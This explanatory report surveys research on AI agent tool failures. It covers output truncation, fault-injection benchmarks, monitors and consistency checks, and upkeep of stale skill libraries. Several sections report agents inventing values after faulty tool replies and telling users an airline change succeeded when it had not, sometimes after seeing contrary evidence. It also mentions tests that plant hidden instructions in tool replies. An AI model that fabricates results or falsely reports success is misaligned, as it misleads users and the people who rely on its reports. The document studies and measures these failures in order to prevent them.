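Suppose an agent runs a data import that produces a 60,000-character log. The import program skips a damaged file, records this in the log's only error line, at character 30,000, and finishes normally. The harness limits each tool result to 24,000 characters, the limit Fan and colleagues use.

If the harness keeps the start of the log, the model sees characters 1 to 24,000. If it keeps the end, the model sees 36,001 to 60,000. If it keeps equal parts of both, the model sees 1 to 12,000 and 48,001 to 60,000. All three leave out the error. The last may be the most misleading, because the model sees a normal start and a normal finish.

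Keeping the end of a program's output makes sense when the program stops at the first serious error, and keeping the start helps when one early error causes many later ones. Neither helps when a program records an error and carries on.

The alternatives have very different costs. The table uses illustrative figures of three characters per token and 20 requests that include the log. Tokens are the units in which models process text and providers charge for it.

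| What the harness adds to the prompt | Tokens per request | Tokens over 20 requests | Does the model see the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 20,000 | 400,000 | Yes, somewhere in 60,000 characters |
| 24,000 characters | 8,000 | 160,000 | No |
| 24,000 characters and a 150-character note on what is missing | 8,050 | 161,000 | No, but it knows there is more |
| 24,000 characters and 1,500 characters of text around error lines | 8,500 | 170,000 | Yes, if the harness recognises the line |
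| A 3,000-character preview with the location of the full log | 1,000 | 20,000 | Only if it searches the file |

A note that output has been cut takes so little to add that there is little reason to leave it out. A harness configuration reproduced in *CASPER* (2026) keeps the first and last 5,000 characters of long output, and its note gives the number of characters removed and suggests a narrower command. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) is told its output limits in its standing instructions. Other tools don't disclose their limits. *AT-AT* (2026), which automatically improves tool descriptions, had to add to one search tool's description that it returned no more than 100 matches. Even with a note, the model still has to find the error, and repeating the command may be slow or have side effects.

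Keeping error lines lets the model see the evidence directly. But the harness has to recognise those lines, usually by searching for words such as "error" or "failed". That search could miss "skipped damaged file", or fill the available space with hundreds of harmless warnings.

Storing the full log is the cheapest option in the table and loses nothing, but searching the log takes another request, which resends the rest of the conversation. The bigger uncertainty is whether the model will search it. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool to recover old results that the harness had removed from the prompt. The models never used it in 36 of 64 test settings, and it didn't improve accuracy. However, those models had usually seen the results already, so they had less reason to look than a model that has seen only a preview.

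A harness can combine these methods. A 3,000-character preview, 1,500 characters around possible errors, and a 150-character note with the location of the full log would take about 1,550 tokens per request. Over 20 requests, that is 31,000 tokens, less than a fifth of what the 24,000-character cut would use. The harness would also need to remove passwords and other secrets from the saved file, which Joshi lists among the steps that harnesses can miss.

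## What do agents do when a tool fails silently?

A model can sometimes tell that a tool has failed even when the harness shows it no error. For example, a car's reported fuel level might be more than its tank can hold, or a list might be shorter than it was a moment ago. Researchers study how often agents notice such signs, and what they do when they miss them, by deliberately causing known faults in test runs, a method called fault injection.

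### How fault injection works

Researchers can test how an agent handles tool failures by causing them deliberately, as engineers have long done with ordinary software. They first run a task with working tools, then repeat it with code between the agent and its tools that replaces one of the tools' replies with a fault, such as a timeout message or a wrong number. Because they know the correct reply, they can tell whether the agent reported the problem, worked around it or used the bad data.

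The agent may also behave differently in the second run by chance. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this problem by recording every tool reply in the first run. When the agent repeats a call, it gets the recorded reply, except for the one reply that was altered. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the variation instead and found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A different end state therefore does not prove that a fault did harm.

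The researcher must also decide how long the fault lasts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave timeouts, network errors and locked databases a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while denied permissions and truncated results never cleared. An agent can get past a temporary fault by retrying, but with a permanent one it has to find another source or report that the data is unavailable.

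### Agents notice error messages more than wrong values

Kraishan tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks in which agents operate simulated file systems, travel bookings, vehicles and other software. Each of the 1,920 trials had at most one injected fault. Three of the four fault types (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. In the fourth, silent type, the call succeeded but the reply contained a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, a changed field or a list with an item missing.

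Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. The rates for the three faults with error messages were within one percentage point of each other, although each fault called for a different response. Agents seem to react to the error message regardless of which fault caused it.

Even 58.8% overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value. In fault-free trials, they reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had in fact succeeded, so some of the reports in the silent trials would probably have occurred anyway. Suppose these unrelated reports are equally common in both kinds of trial and independent of whether the agent notices the fault. Then the share *d* of trials in which it noticed the wrong value satisfies

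1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − 0.268) = 0.588,

which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. The same correction lowers the figure for error messages only slightly, from 91.3% to about 88%.

Agents can't be expected to notice every silent failure, since a share price that is off by 20% may not look odd to an agent that has never seen the right one. Kraishan's measure also relies on a judge model, which decided from each agent's written reaction whether it had treated the result as a problem, so an agent that noticed but didn't say so counted as not noticing. The judge's labels matched a human's on 85.9% of the trials both labelled.

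Mazumder and Lia found a similar weakness when they tested agents on twelve types of fault, grouped into three families. The first family is tool errors, which are timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed fields. The second is bad data, which can be stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty. The third is security faults, which put hidden instructions or false claims into a tool's replies or description. Each type has ten scenarios, and automatic rules decide whether the agent handled each one properly. An agent given bad data passes only if it flags the defect.

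| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same scores in two harnesses) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Across all five configurations, agents passed 92% of the scenarios with tool errors and 47.5% of those with bad data. Models differed most on empty results, where DeepSeek passed nine of ten scenarios and Llama and GPT-4.1 mini passed one each. In one stale-data scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Llama and both Gemini configurations presented that figure as current, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

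Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the result as a hypothesis. The result is more convincing alongside Kraishan's, which came from different tasks, mostly different models and a different scoring method.

### From bad data to confident wrong answers

Missing a fault does less harm if the agent never uses the bad data, so Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks with known answers. The 2,100 faulted runs covered nine fault types. They counted an answer as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

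| Model | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

"Fabrication" here includes wrong answers in which the agent invented nothing. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, with no hint of a problem, when the correct figure was $48,750.

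Agents fabricated most often after truncated results like this one, in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission, they fabricated in only 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their figures support this only weakly, since fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. DeepSeek's overall fabrication rate was less than a third of any other model's, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated results.

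Agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, but in only 7.0% when they retried it three or more times. With truncated or malformed data, agents rarely repeated the call at all. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data.

The researchers also ran the same tasks with the fault in the same place, changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. This is direct evidence that concealment does damage, because reporting the failure cut fabrication by more than half on average compared with returning misleading data. The benefit depends on the model. DeepSeek's rate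 fell from 25% to zero, but the smaller Llama's fell only from 37% to 33%.

Counts of wrong answers are more reliable than detailed accounts of how agents went wrong, because graders agree on them more often. Kaynar and colleagues first tried to sort runs into behaviours such as retry loops, drift from the task and fabrication. Two judge models chose the same category for only 67% of 216 runs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the same judges compared final answers with the known correct ones, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. Kraishan dropped a three-way classification of agents' reactions after its kappa against a human reached only 0.47.

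### False reports of success

In the refund example, the wrapper reported success although no money had moved. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar case with newer models. A user asked the agent to change an airline reservation, and the tool returned "success" without changing anything. The agent could discover this by rereading the reservation. Each agent faced the fault only on tasks it had already completed without a fault.

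| Model | Runs | Saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the change | Saw it only afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In all 84 runs where the agent had not seen the unchanged reservation in time, it treated the change as made, for example by telling the user so. It did the same in 17 of the 57 runs where it had seen the reservation first. So most of these false successes came from not looking, and the rest from disregarding what the agent had seen. He et al. argue that fault-injection studies should report the two separately, because an agent can't ignore evidence it never saw.

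The interface strongly affected whether agents checked the result. In a paired test with four of the models, He and colleagues removed the interface's cue to read the reservation back. Without it, the number of runs in which agents got the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which they accepted the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked here, although it had the best score in AgentCheck. This may be partly because He et al. ran it with its reasoning mode off, but the result is also a reason not to rank models on a single test.

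### Instructions, reasoning and retries

Telling agents to check their results made no real difference to how often they detected silent faults in a test by Kraishan. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning helped models that only had to judge a single output. Noticing a bad value in the middle of a long task may be harder.

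Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly on faults with an explicit error, but rose from 38% to 40% on truncated results. An agent that thinks its data is complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a much larger effect from a prompt, which cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold on domains that were not used to select it. In those tests, the failed tool returned an unusable reply and the agent had no other way to get the value, so it had more reason to suspect a problem than an agent given half of a valid table. None of the nine production agent frameworks audited in the study specified what the model should do when a tool fails, so many developers could still benefit from a better prompt.

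The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions from the same family. The reasoning versions reported problems less often, by 6.2 percentage points for Claude, 4.0 for DeepSeek and 16.6 for Qwen, though only the Qwen gap is clearly reliable. The reasoning versions also changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points overall, but did not recover more often. These figures combine all four faults, including the three with error messages. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from the same four models and found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

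The two results are compatible because Kraishan scored what agents said about a tool's reply, while Kaynar and colleagues scored their final answers. A model that detects something odd in the reply and changes its approach without mentioning it would score poorly on Kraishan's measure but well on the other.

Better error handling in the harness mainly helps when a tool reports an error. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries around Llama, their weakest agent, and its passes on timeouts rose from three out of ten to ten. Retries didn't help with stale data, where passes went from four to three, because a stale reply contains no error to trigger a retry. Passes on denied permissions also rose from three to ten, but probably because the test altered a single call, whereas a real denial would usually persist.

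### A second model that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also gave the agent a Monitor, a second, stronger model backed by ordinary code. Once an error appears, the Monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, code checks whether the answer's main values appear anywhere in the tool outputs, and recalculates simple totals and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. The Monitor model then checks whether the answer addresses the right question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

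An earlier design only asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so it did little better than chance.

With the final Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models improved most, one from 19% to 39% correct and the other from 33% to 55%. DeepSeek rose from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku's fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Since the Monitor was stronger than any of the agents, some of the gain may come from its advice on how to recover.

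The Monitor was least effective on truncated results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. Its final check couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows.

### Evidence, permission to abstain and enforcement

The counting rule that Dip and colleagues use gives the harness evidence that the Monitor lacks. Suppose 1,200 records meet condition A and 500 meet "A and not B". The other 700 must then meet "A and B". If the API drops the filter for B from that last request, it returns 1,200 again, and the parts add up to 1,700 when they should add up to 1,200. At least one of the three replies must be wrong. (The numbers are an illustration.)

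Dip and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, 36 counting questions about a simulated catalogue whose silent faults recurred on every call. Without protection, 74.0% of the models' answers were wrong.

A judge model that saw only the API's reply barely helped. The share of wrong answers was still 71.7% when the judge advised the agent and 70.8% when the harness blocked replies the judge rejected. When the judge also saw the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs. With this judge, 71.2% of answers were still wrong when it advised the agent, but only 6.1% were wrong when the harness blocked replies based on the same verdicts.

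A direct warning from the consistency check did little better than advice, with 70.1% of answers wrong. The agents noticed the warning but still gave a number. In tests with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The tasks may have encouraged them to answer by asking for "count=" followed by a number, with no stated way to decline.

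When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers after a warning fell to 18.2%. With the same prompt but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so permission to abstain helps only when the agent has a reason to use it. Even with both the check and permission to abstain, the share of wrong answers ranged from zero to 59% depending on the model.

SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, takes the decision away from the model:

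1. The harness runs the consistency check on each filtered count.
2. If the check fails, the harness repeats the request once.
3. If it fails again, the harness removes the number before the model sees the reply.
4. The harness rejects a final count that did not come from a verified query. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under silent faults, including results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

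| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models (mean) | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without a check and responded best to a warning, while Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. Warnings also reduced the GPT-5.6 models' correct answers on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, compared with 98.1% under SilentGuard. These results are harder to verify than the others because Dip and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 tests on a company platform and cannot release the logs.

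Removing the suspect count mattered. When a variant accepted only verified counts but left the suspect one visible, the open-weight models gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time on average, and one did so 24.8% of the time. Agents often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

### The price of withholding answers

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving none. Under faults, the open-weight models said that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. (Some were correct without protection because a fault does not always change the count.) Whether this is a good trade depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *λ*, SilentGuard is better under these faults when

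*λ* > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.19.

SilentGuard is worth using even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. In practice, most calls have no fault. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, an unprotected agent would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of its answers wrong.

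The harness could try to repair the count. In the example above, it could subtract 500 from 1,200 and report 700, but that works only if the other two replies are right, and the check can't establish that. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that recounts by another route. It raised correct answers to 57.3%, with 3.0% wrong, on the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on 216 cases without a model. The repairing version returned 102 wrong counts, against 53 for SilentGuard, and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

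Sometimes the harness can help the agent recover. On nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave the open-weight models documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of this improvement came from a simpler check that rejects any request with parameter names not on the API's published list, which gives the agent an error it can act on. That check alone left 21.0% of answers wrong, but it failed completely when the documentation gave the right name for a date filter and the wrong date format.

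### Faults that no counting rule can catch

A wrong count passes the check if the API makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose condition B is "status is pass", but the API also counts records marked "pass with warnings". It might return 800 for "A and B" and 400 for "A and not B". These add up to 1,200, so the check passes, although the correct count for "A and B" is 700. The same problem can occur if an API searches for word stems or returns false but mutually consistent counts to every query. Only an independent source of data would expose these errors.

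The rule can also raise false alarms. Records with no value for B may appear in neither "A and B" nor "A and not B", so those two counts add up to less than the count for A even when all three are correct. The check also fails if the API cannot process "not", even though the original count may be right.

The counting rule also can't detect the agent's own mistakes, because it tests whether the API answered the query it received, and the agent may have sent the wrong query. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers that had passed SilentGuard's other checks on real APIs. The counting rule would have caught only eight. In 14 cases the agent had left out a condition, and in the other 38 it had sent a different query whose results were consistent with each other.

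## Why do stored skills go out of date?

Stored skills become less reliable for two main reasons. The software they describe can change before anyone updates them, and an agent can then send the wrong request, as with the refund skill that still pointed to /v1/refunds. An agent that keeps adding and editing skills can also make its own collection worse.

### How an agent gets and uses a skill

The idea of a growing skill library goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. It wrote code to carry out a task, checked that the code worked and saved it for later tasks. Research has grown quickly since then. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026.

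Coding agents now commonly use text packages instead. A package is a folder with a SKILL.md file that explains a procedure in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, ships such skills with its source code for jobs such as debugging.

Li divides the life of a skill into eight stages. In a typical system, the main ones work like this:

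1. A person writes the skill, or a model drafts it from the record of an earlier task.
2. A test, a person or another model checks the draft.
3. The harness saves it in the library.
4. When a new task arrives, the harness chooses which skills to put in the prompt. Some harnesses include the whole library, while others search for skills that resemble the task and may let a model reject the results.
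5. The model reads the skill and follows it, or runs its scripts. (A weaker model may fail to load or follow a skill that is perfectly valid.)
6. Someone, or the agent itself, revises, merges or deletes skills.

Many systems neglect to correct or remove the information they store. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on correcting or removing it. They warn that an old record can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the record as expired.

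A good skill can save a lot of work. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one task for each of ten software projects and scored the results out of 10. The model averaged 5.88 with neither skills nor source code, 8.68 with skills alone and 8.64 with source code alone. But it used about 52,000 tokens per run with the skills and 273,000 with the source code. An expert had revised these skills and checked them against the right version of each project. Skills that models write unaided may help much less. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which human-curated skills raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points and model-written skills did not raise it.

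### When a software release makes a skill stale

The web framework Flask removed an old way of setting an application's environment mode in version 2.3.0. Duan and colleagues have a skill for version 2.2.5 that covers the old method in prose, in a reference table and in a script. One line of the script sets an environment variable called FLASK_ENV. A program can set an environment variable with any name, so this line should still run under 2.3.0 but silently have no effect. Another line reads the property app.env, which no longer exists, so it should fail with an error.

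Duan and colleagues call this "silent staleness". The harness can still find and load the skill, and the model has no sign that anything is wrong with the skill.

Their benchmark tests whether agents can update skills after a release. It covers 105 releases of 57 public projects, mostly in AI and machine learning. For each release, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a set of skills for the previous version, and an expert chose the better set, revised it and checked it against the code. A script then searched the skills for anything the release had changed. The researchers checked each candidate line against the patch (the record of the code changes) and added stale lines the script had missed. They identified 12,217 stale lines in total, with a median of 92 per release.

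The benchmark measures how well agents repair stale skills, and it includes only releases that made some lines stale. The researchers also favoured releases that changed commands, defaults or interfaces. The benchmark therefore can't show how often skills go stale.

Six models received the old skills and the patch, and had up to 50 turns to make the update. If *G* is the set of stale lines and *R* is the set of old lines that the agent changed or deleted, then

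recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|, precision = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, and F1 = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|).

As an illustration, suppose a skill library has 92 stale lines, and an agent changes 100 lines, 69 of which were stale. The agent's recall is 75%, its precision is 69% and its F1 is about 72%. This result is slightly better than the best model's average in the test, but it leaves 23 stale lines in the library.

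| Model | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Runs that reached every affected file (%) | Runs that used up their turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3 | 72.4 | 78.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 55.7 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0 | 71.6 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8 | 73.3 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9 | 74.9 | 9.5 | 68.6 |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the stale lines, more than any other model, but on average it changed nearly three times as many lines as were stale. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the stale lines, and in a fifth of its runs it changed nothing.

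Finding the right files was part of the difficulty. On 20 of the hardest releases, Duan and colleagues gave the models a list of the skill files that contained stale lines, and the average F1 rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. The models still missed stale lines in those files or changed valid ones.

F1 gives credit for any change to a stale line, even if the new instruction is also wrong. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore also judged the finished skills. Their top three models matched the top three by F1, but both judges were among the models being judged. Duan and colleagues also did not run any tasks with the updated skills, so the effect of a leftover stale line on task performance remains unknown.

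### Telling assumptions from passing mentions

If a harness flagged every change to a version, address or setting mentioned in a skill, it would raise false alarms, because skills mention many values they don't depend on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a value operational if the skill relies on it to run or to give a correct result, and incidental if changing it would make no difference. For example, a version number is usually operational in an install command, but it is incidental in a comment.

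They treat each operational value as a contract, meaning a condition that must stay true for the skill to work. Their system, SkillGuard, monitors these contracts in four steps:

1. Pattern-matching code finds explicit values such as versions, addresses and command flags. A language model adds assumptions that patterns miss, such as the format of a reply.
2. The language model labels each value operational or incidental, and SkillGuard ignores the incidental ones.
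3. SkillGuard compares the rest with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package registries.
4. If a contract no longer holds, SkillGuard gives a model the broken assumption and its location in the skill, and asks for a repair.

In the test with known changes, SkillGuard received the old and new values and only had to decide whether each change affected the skill. None of the five language models tested raised a false alarm, so precision was 100%. Recall ranged from 24% to 76%. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest recall, catching 32 of the 42 changes listed in its detailed results (95% confidence interval 62% to 88%). It had also proposed the benchmark's invented changes, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

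SkillGuard also raised no false alarms in 599 cases where no alarm was needed. The 250 cases in which a value changed without affecting the procedure are more convincing evidence than the other 349, in which the skill was unchanged or had only formatting changes. A simpler monitor that checked every value had a false-alarm rate of 40% and caught only 30% of the real changes.

The live test was harder because SkillGuard had to find the changes itself. Fan, Tian and colleagues first labelled 49 real skills and found that 22 had drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 55%.

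A later review reclassified the two apparent false alarms as real drift. One was a documentation link that now redirects to another page, which Fan, Tian and colleagues themselves give as an example of a change that may be harmless. If the people who drew the distinction between drift and harmless change find it hard to apply, a model will too. In a separate audit of 200 values, SkillGuard recognised 83.4% of those that people had labelled operational.

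Detection and repair also depend on the type of change. With Qwen3.6-Plus, SkillGuard detected all eight changes to addresses and version numbers, but only three of five changes to data formats. It detected two of three changes to login methods and repaired none, because a new login method usually requires a new procedure, not just a new value.

Knowing which assumption has failed makes a stale skill much easier to repair. A model repaired 2 of 20 skills when told only that they were stale, and 25 of 32 when given the broken contract. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20. The difference between the description and the contract is not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may come from having any specific description.

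### A deployment skill with a version, an address and a flag

Suppose a company has the following skill for putting a new version of its online shop into use. (The skill and the tool, Shipit, are invented.)

- Step 1: Install Shipit with `pip install shipit==2.4`.
- Step 2: Run `shipit deploy --wait`, which finishes when the new version of the shop is running.
- Step 3: Request `shop.example/v1/health` and check that the reply is "ok".
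- Note: Shipit 2.4 was the latest release when we wrote this. The guide is at `shipit.example/docs`.

The number 2.4 in step 1 and the address in step 3 are operational. The 2.4 in the note is incidental, and so is the guide's address, because no step uses it.

| What changes | Should it raise an alarm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shipit 2.5 comes out | No | Step 1 still installs 2.4 |
| The package registry removes Shipit 2.4 | Yes | Step 1 fails |
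| The guide moves to another address | No | The procedure works without it |
| The health check moves to `/v2/health`, and the old address returns an error | Yes | Step 3 fails although the shop may be fine |
| The shop moves to a new server, and the old one keeps replying "ok" | Yes | Step 3 passes whatever state the new server is in |
| A server update makes `--wait` finish as soon as the upload is complete | Yes | The agent may check the shop before the new version is running |

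The last two changes are the most dangerous because every command still succeeds. A monitor that only tests whether the address replies and the flag exists would miss both. To catch them, the company would have to deploy a test version and check that it appears on the right server.

The lines also depend on each other. If the registry removes Shipit 2.4 and an agent repairs step 1 by installing 3.0, which renames `--wait`, step 1 works again but step 2 fails because it still uses the old name. Fan, Tian and colleagues list repairs with this kind of coupling among those that SkillGuard handles poorly.

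### When an agent damages its own library

Skills can also decay when nothing outside the library has changed. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a system where a stronger "teacher" model helps a weaker "student". When the student fails a training task, the teacher attempts it too. A third agent compares the two attempts and drafts a change to the student's skills. The system keeps the change only if the student then succeeds at the task, so every saved edit has fixed at least one failure.

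The library still deteriorated. Shi and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without access to the history of past edits, and found three kinds of drift:

- **Case-specific drift.** One skill told the student how to copy numbers from documents. An edit told it to keep units, as in "10 mg". A later edit told it to drop units that the question had already given, and another changed the rule again for currencies. Each edit suited the latest question and shifted the rule for earlier ones.
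- **Bloat.** The spreadsheet skills grew to 50 rules, some of which applied only to particular cells, such as P6:Q6. With the edit history, the agent covered the same ground in 6 more general rules.
- **Destructive updates.** One rule contained a working method for calculating bonuses across income tiers. A later edit, made to fix a different problem, pushed it towards general advice to write executable code, which weakened the bonus method.

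The edit history helps because it shows the agent why each rule exists and which tasks led to it. The table gives the student's test scores in percent.

| Benchmark | No skills | Skills, no edit history | Skills with edit history | Rules without and with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions answered by search) | 68.1 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 17 and 15 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 9.3 | 14.6 | 24.3 | 50 and 6 |
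| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 86.9 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 9 and 9 |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 22.4 | 27.4 | 54.8 | 5 and 4 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 30.6 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 4 and 4 |

Bloat could explain the difference on spreadsheets, but not on mathematics, where the score halved although the library had only one extra rule. On mathematics, the rules' content evidently matters more than their number. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

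A bad edit can also affect later edits. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up skills over a series of tasks, found that once an agent saves an incorrect skill, later tasks often inherit the error. It also reports that the strongest skill libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent kept revising, while weaker ones contained many narrow skills.

### Does a larger library work less well?

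Zhang, Cui and colleagues argue that the growth of a skill library itself harms the agent's performance. The agent keeps adding skills without measuring whether they help, so near-duplicates and stale skills crowd out useful ones when the harness searches the library. A misleading skill then enters the prompt, and the agent fails more often without any error message. The researchers define "library drift" as the point where the library makes the agent perform worse than it would with no skills.

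Their own experiment gives little direct evidence for this account. Claude Opus 4.7 practised on 60 difficult programming problems over 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on 40 others. With a limit of 50 active skills, its success rate rose by 32.8 percentage points. With a limit of 100, the average gain was almost the same, at 31.7 points, but individual runs varied more, from 17 to 44. They did not test an unlimited library, which is the case their argument is mainly about.

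*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) tested much larger libraries on household tasks from ALFWorld. As the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, the success rate fell from 43.4% to 35.9% for an agent that relied on search, but only from 51.0% to 49.4% for one that had a language model rank the skills. These losses are small for a tenfold increase, especially since the share of deliberately damaged skills also rose from 15% to 90%. Because both changed together, the test can't separate the effect of library size from that of damaged skills.

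SkillOps tries to maintain such a library. It describes each skill by what it needs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. Song and colleagues also call this description a contract, but it mainly shows whether skills fit together, while SkillGuard's contracts cover the outside world. If one skill produces a list and the next expects a single name, SkillOps can add a converter between them. It also scores each skill on successful use, duplication, compatibility, failure rate and whether it has a check, then uses the scores to merge, repair or remove skills.

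When Song and colleagues cleaned a library of 200 skills for seven existing agents, success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. The agents that relied on simple searches gained 1.0 to 2.9 points. The maintenance needed almost no language model calls.

SkillOps also has its own planner, and with 2,000 skills it beat the next-best agent by 31 points. Most of that lead probably comes from the test's set-up, because the other agents did not get the correct details for each step, such as which object to move. In an earlier test with 200 skills, the other agents did get those details, and SkillOps led by 8.9 points. SkillOps scored 79.5% in both tests.

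### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Changes in values that a harness can look up, such as versions and addresses | Unstated assumptions, and commands that still run but behave differently |
| Review after each release | Changes visible in the software's patch | Changes to online services that publish no patch, and lines the reviewer overlooks |
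| Validation before saving | Skills that don't work on the day | Later changes, and damage to other tasks |
| Pruning by results | Skills that often lead to failure | Stale skills that the agent rarely uses, and failures recorded as successes |

Contracts and release reviews work well together. Agents in the release benchmark did better when they knew which skill files to look at, and a contract records where each assumption appears. A reviewer who reads the patch carefully can catch changes in behaviour that no registry lists.

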